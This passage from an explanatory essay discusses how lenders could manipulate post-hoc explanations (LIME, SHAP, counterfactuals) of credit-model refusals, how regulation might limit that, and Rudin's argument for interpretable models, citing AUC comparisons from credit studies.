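Explanation methods disagree, and nothing in the model determines which explanation gives the true reason for a refusal. An explanation can also refer only to the model's input columns, which describe the applicant coarsely and incompletely. A provider who wants both an accurate model and explanations that nobody can contest may therefore be able to get them by choosing among ordinary explanations, without building a deceptive model like Slack and colleagues' two-rule classifier.

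Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, describe how explanations could be manipulated after a model is in use. A lender could switch to another explanation method, although a sudden change of format might attract attention. It could keep the method but change a setting, such as LIME's kernel width or SHAP's background rows. If the method uses random samples, the lender could also run it repeatedly and send the explanation it prefers. Hwang and colleagues' repeated runs of SHAP suggest that this last option would often work.

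Counterfactual explanations give the lender even more choice. Goethals and colleagues applied several algorithms to one refused applicant in a data set of Australian credit applications. One algorithm changed only whether the applicant had a bank account, another changed only the value for other investments, and a third changed all 14 columns, including sex. Some algorithms also let the user choose which columns may appear in the explanation. A lender that excludes sex will never send a letter saying that a man with the same record would have got the loan.

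A lender might do this to hide discrimination, to avoid blame for a bad model, or for commercial reasons. The invented lender above might prefer to cite credit history, since the applicant can't dispute it or change it quickly. A lender that sells savings products might prefer an explanation that recommends saving more. Each explanation would be technically correct, which makes the practice hard to prove. Goethals and colleagues describe these possibilities but don't show how often lenders act on them.

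US law somewhat limits lenders' freedom to choose which explanation to give. Lenders may not omit a principal reason, so one that always left out sex when sex was decisive would break the rules. But the commentary on those rules allows several baselines, and what counts as a principal reason can depend on the baseline. Regulators could narrow the choice by requiring lenders to fix the method, settings, baseline and random seed before they see results. They could also require more than one explanation, as Goethals and colleagues note, citing research that found several explanations can benefit loan applicants.

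Such rules would stop a lender from picking a convenient explanation for each applicant, but not from choosing a convenient method for everyone at the start or altering the model itself. An auditor who can query the model can change the suspect column directly instead of relying on the lender's explanation. Applicants usually can't, so Bordt's argument is hard to answer in their case.

### Models that can be read directly

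Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, proposes avoiding the problem by using a model that people can understand without a separate explanation. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that a perfectly faithful explanation would be equivalent to the original model, making the original unnecessary, and that any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. She also disputes the belief that interpretable models are generally less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful columns.

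Rudin's evidence includes a 2018 competition on credit data run by the scoring company FICO. Her team compared methods ranging from deep networks to classical statistical models, found that their accuracy differed by less than 1%, and submitted an interpretable model.

The first argument is strong against LIME, which replaces the model with a simpler one, but weaker against other methods. An explanation of one decision doesn't have to reproduce the model everywhere. The statement "with a balance of 16%, the model would have approved you" is exactly true if the lender has run the model and checked. There may still be no training case that supports that approval, as with the unjustified counterfactuals discussed earlier, but that would be a fault in the model.

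Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, go further than Rudin and call LIME's coefficients for a refused applicant a rationalisation, because LIME would give another applicant different coefficients for the same model. That difference alone is not a convincing objection, since a nonlinear model responds differently to different people. They also assume that LIME's linear model would refuse the applicant. LIME doesn't guarantee even this, because its fit may not match the original model's decision for that applicant.

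Babic and colleagues don't think interpretable models are always the solution, because a simple model that performs as well as a complex one can be very difficult to find and sometimes may not exist. They would rather have institutions justify a model's expected benefits and harms, even if nobody can explain its individual predictions. A lender could reasonably defend its model to the public this way. But US law entitles applicants to be told the factors the lender actually scored, which a general justification doesn't provide.

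The accuracy a lender loses by using a simpler model depends on the data. In Blattner and Spiess's study, the logistic regression had an AUC of 0.820, against 0.871 for XGBoost and 0.860 for the larger network. Across hundreds of thousands of applicants, that difference means many bad loans or unnecessary refusals.

However, this gap may overstate how much performance a lender loses by using an interpretable model, because the logistic regression wasn't the best possible simple model. Some of the companies submitted their own models. One used only 20 columns and a proprietary design intended to be transparent, and another combined four generalised linear models, the family that includes logistic regression. The study doesn't report which model got which score, but five of the six company models reached an AUC of at least 0.863, so at least one of these two did. A lender should try simple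 models like these on its own data before concluding that it needs a deep network.

Even with an interpretable model, the main reason for a refusal can depend on the baseline, as it did with the invented lender's one-line formula. But anyone with the formula can see this and work out what each possible change would achieve. The lender could print the weights in the letter, although competitors would then see them too.

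Another reply to Rudin is that post-hoc methods can be exact. For decision trees and boosted trees, TreeSHAP computes Shapley values exactly by following the branches of the trees instead of sampling sets of columns. With fixed background rows, the same applicant always gets the same attributions. This helps a lender that uses XGBoost, but it removes only the sampling error, not the other problems with Shapley values. A lender that switches to a deep network can no longer use TreeSHAP.

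Attributions are easier to defend for finding faults in a model than for justifying a refusal. Goethals and colleagues, following Bordt, give the example of data scientists who debug a model for their own company. Those who compute the explanations and those who use them then want the same thing, and disagreement between methods can be helpful because each may reveal a different fault. If SHAP gives a large attribution to the application number, a developer can remove that column, retrain the model and see whether it still predicts well. The developer loses an afternoon if it was a false alarm. An applicant who receives the wrong reason has no comparable way to check it, and may not apply again.
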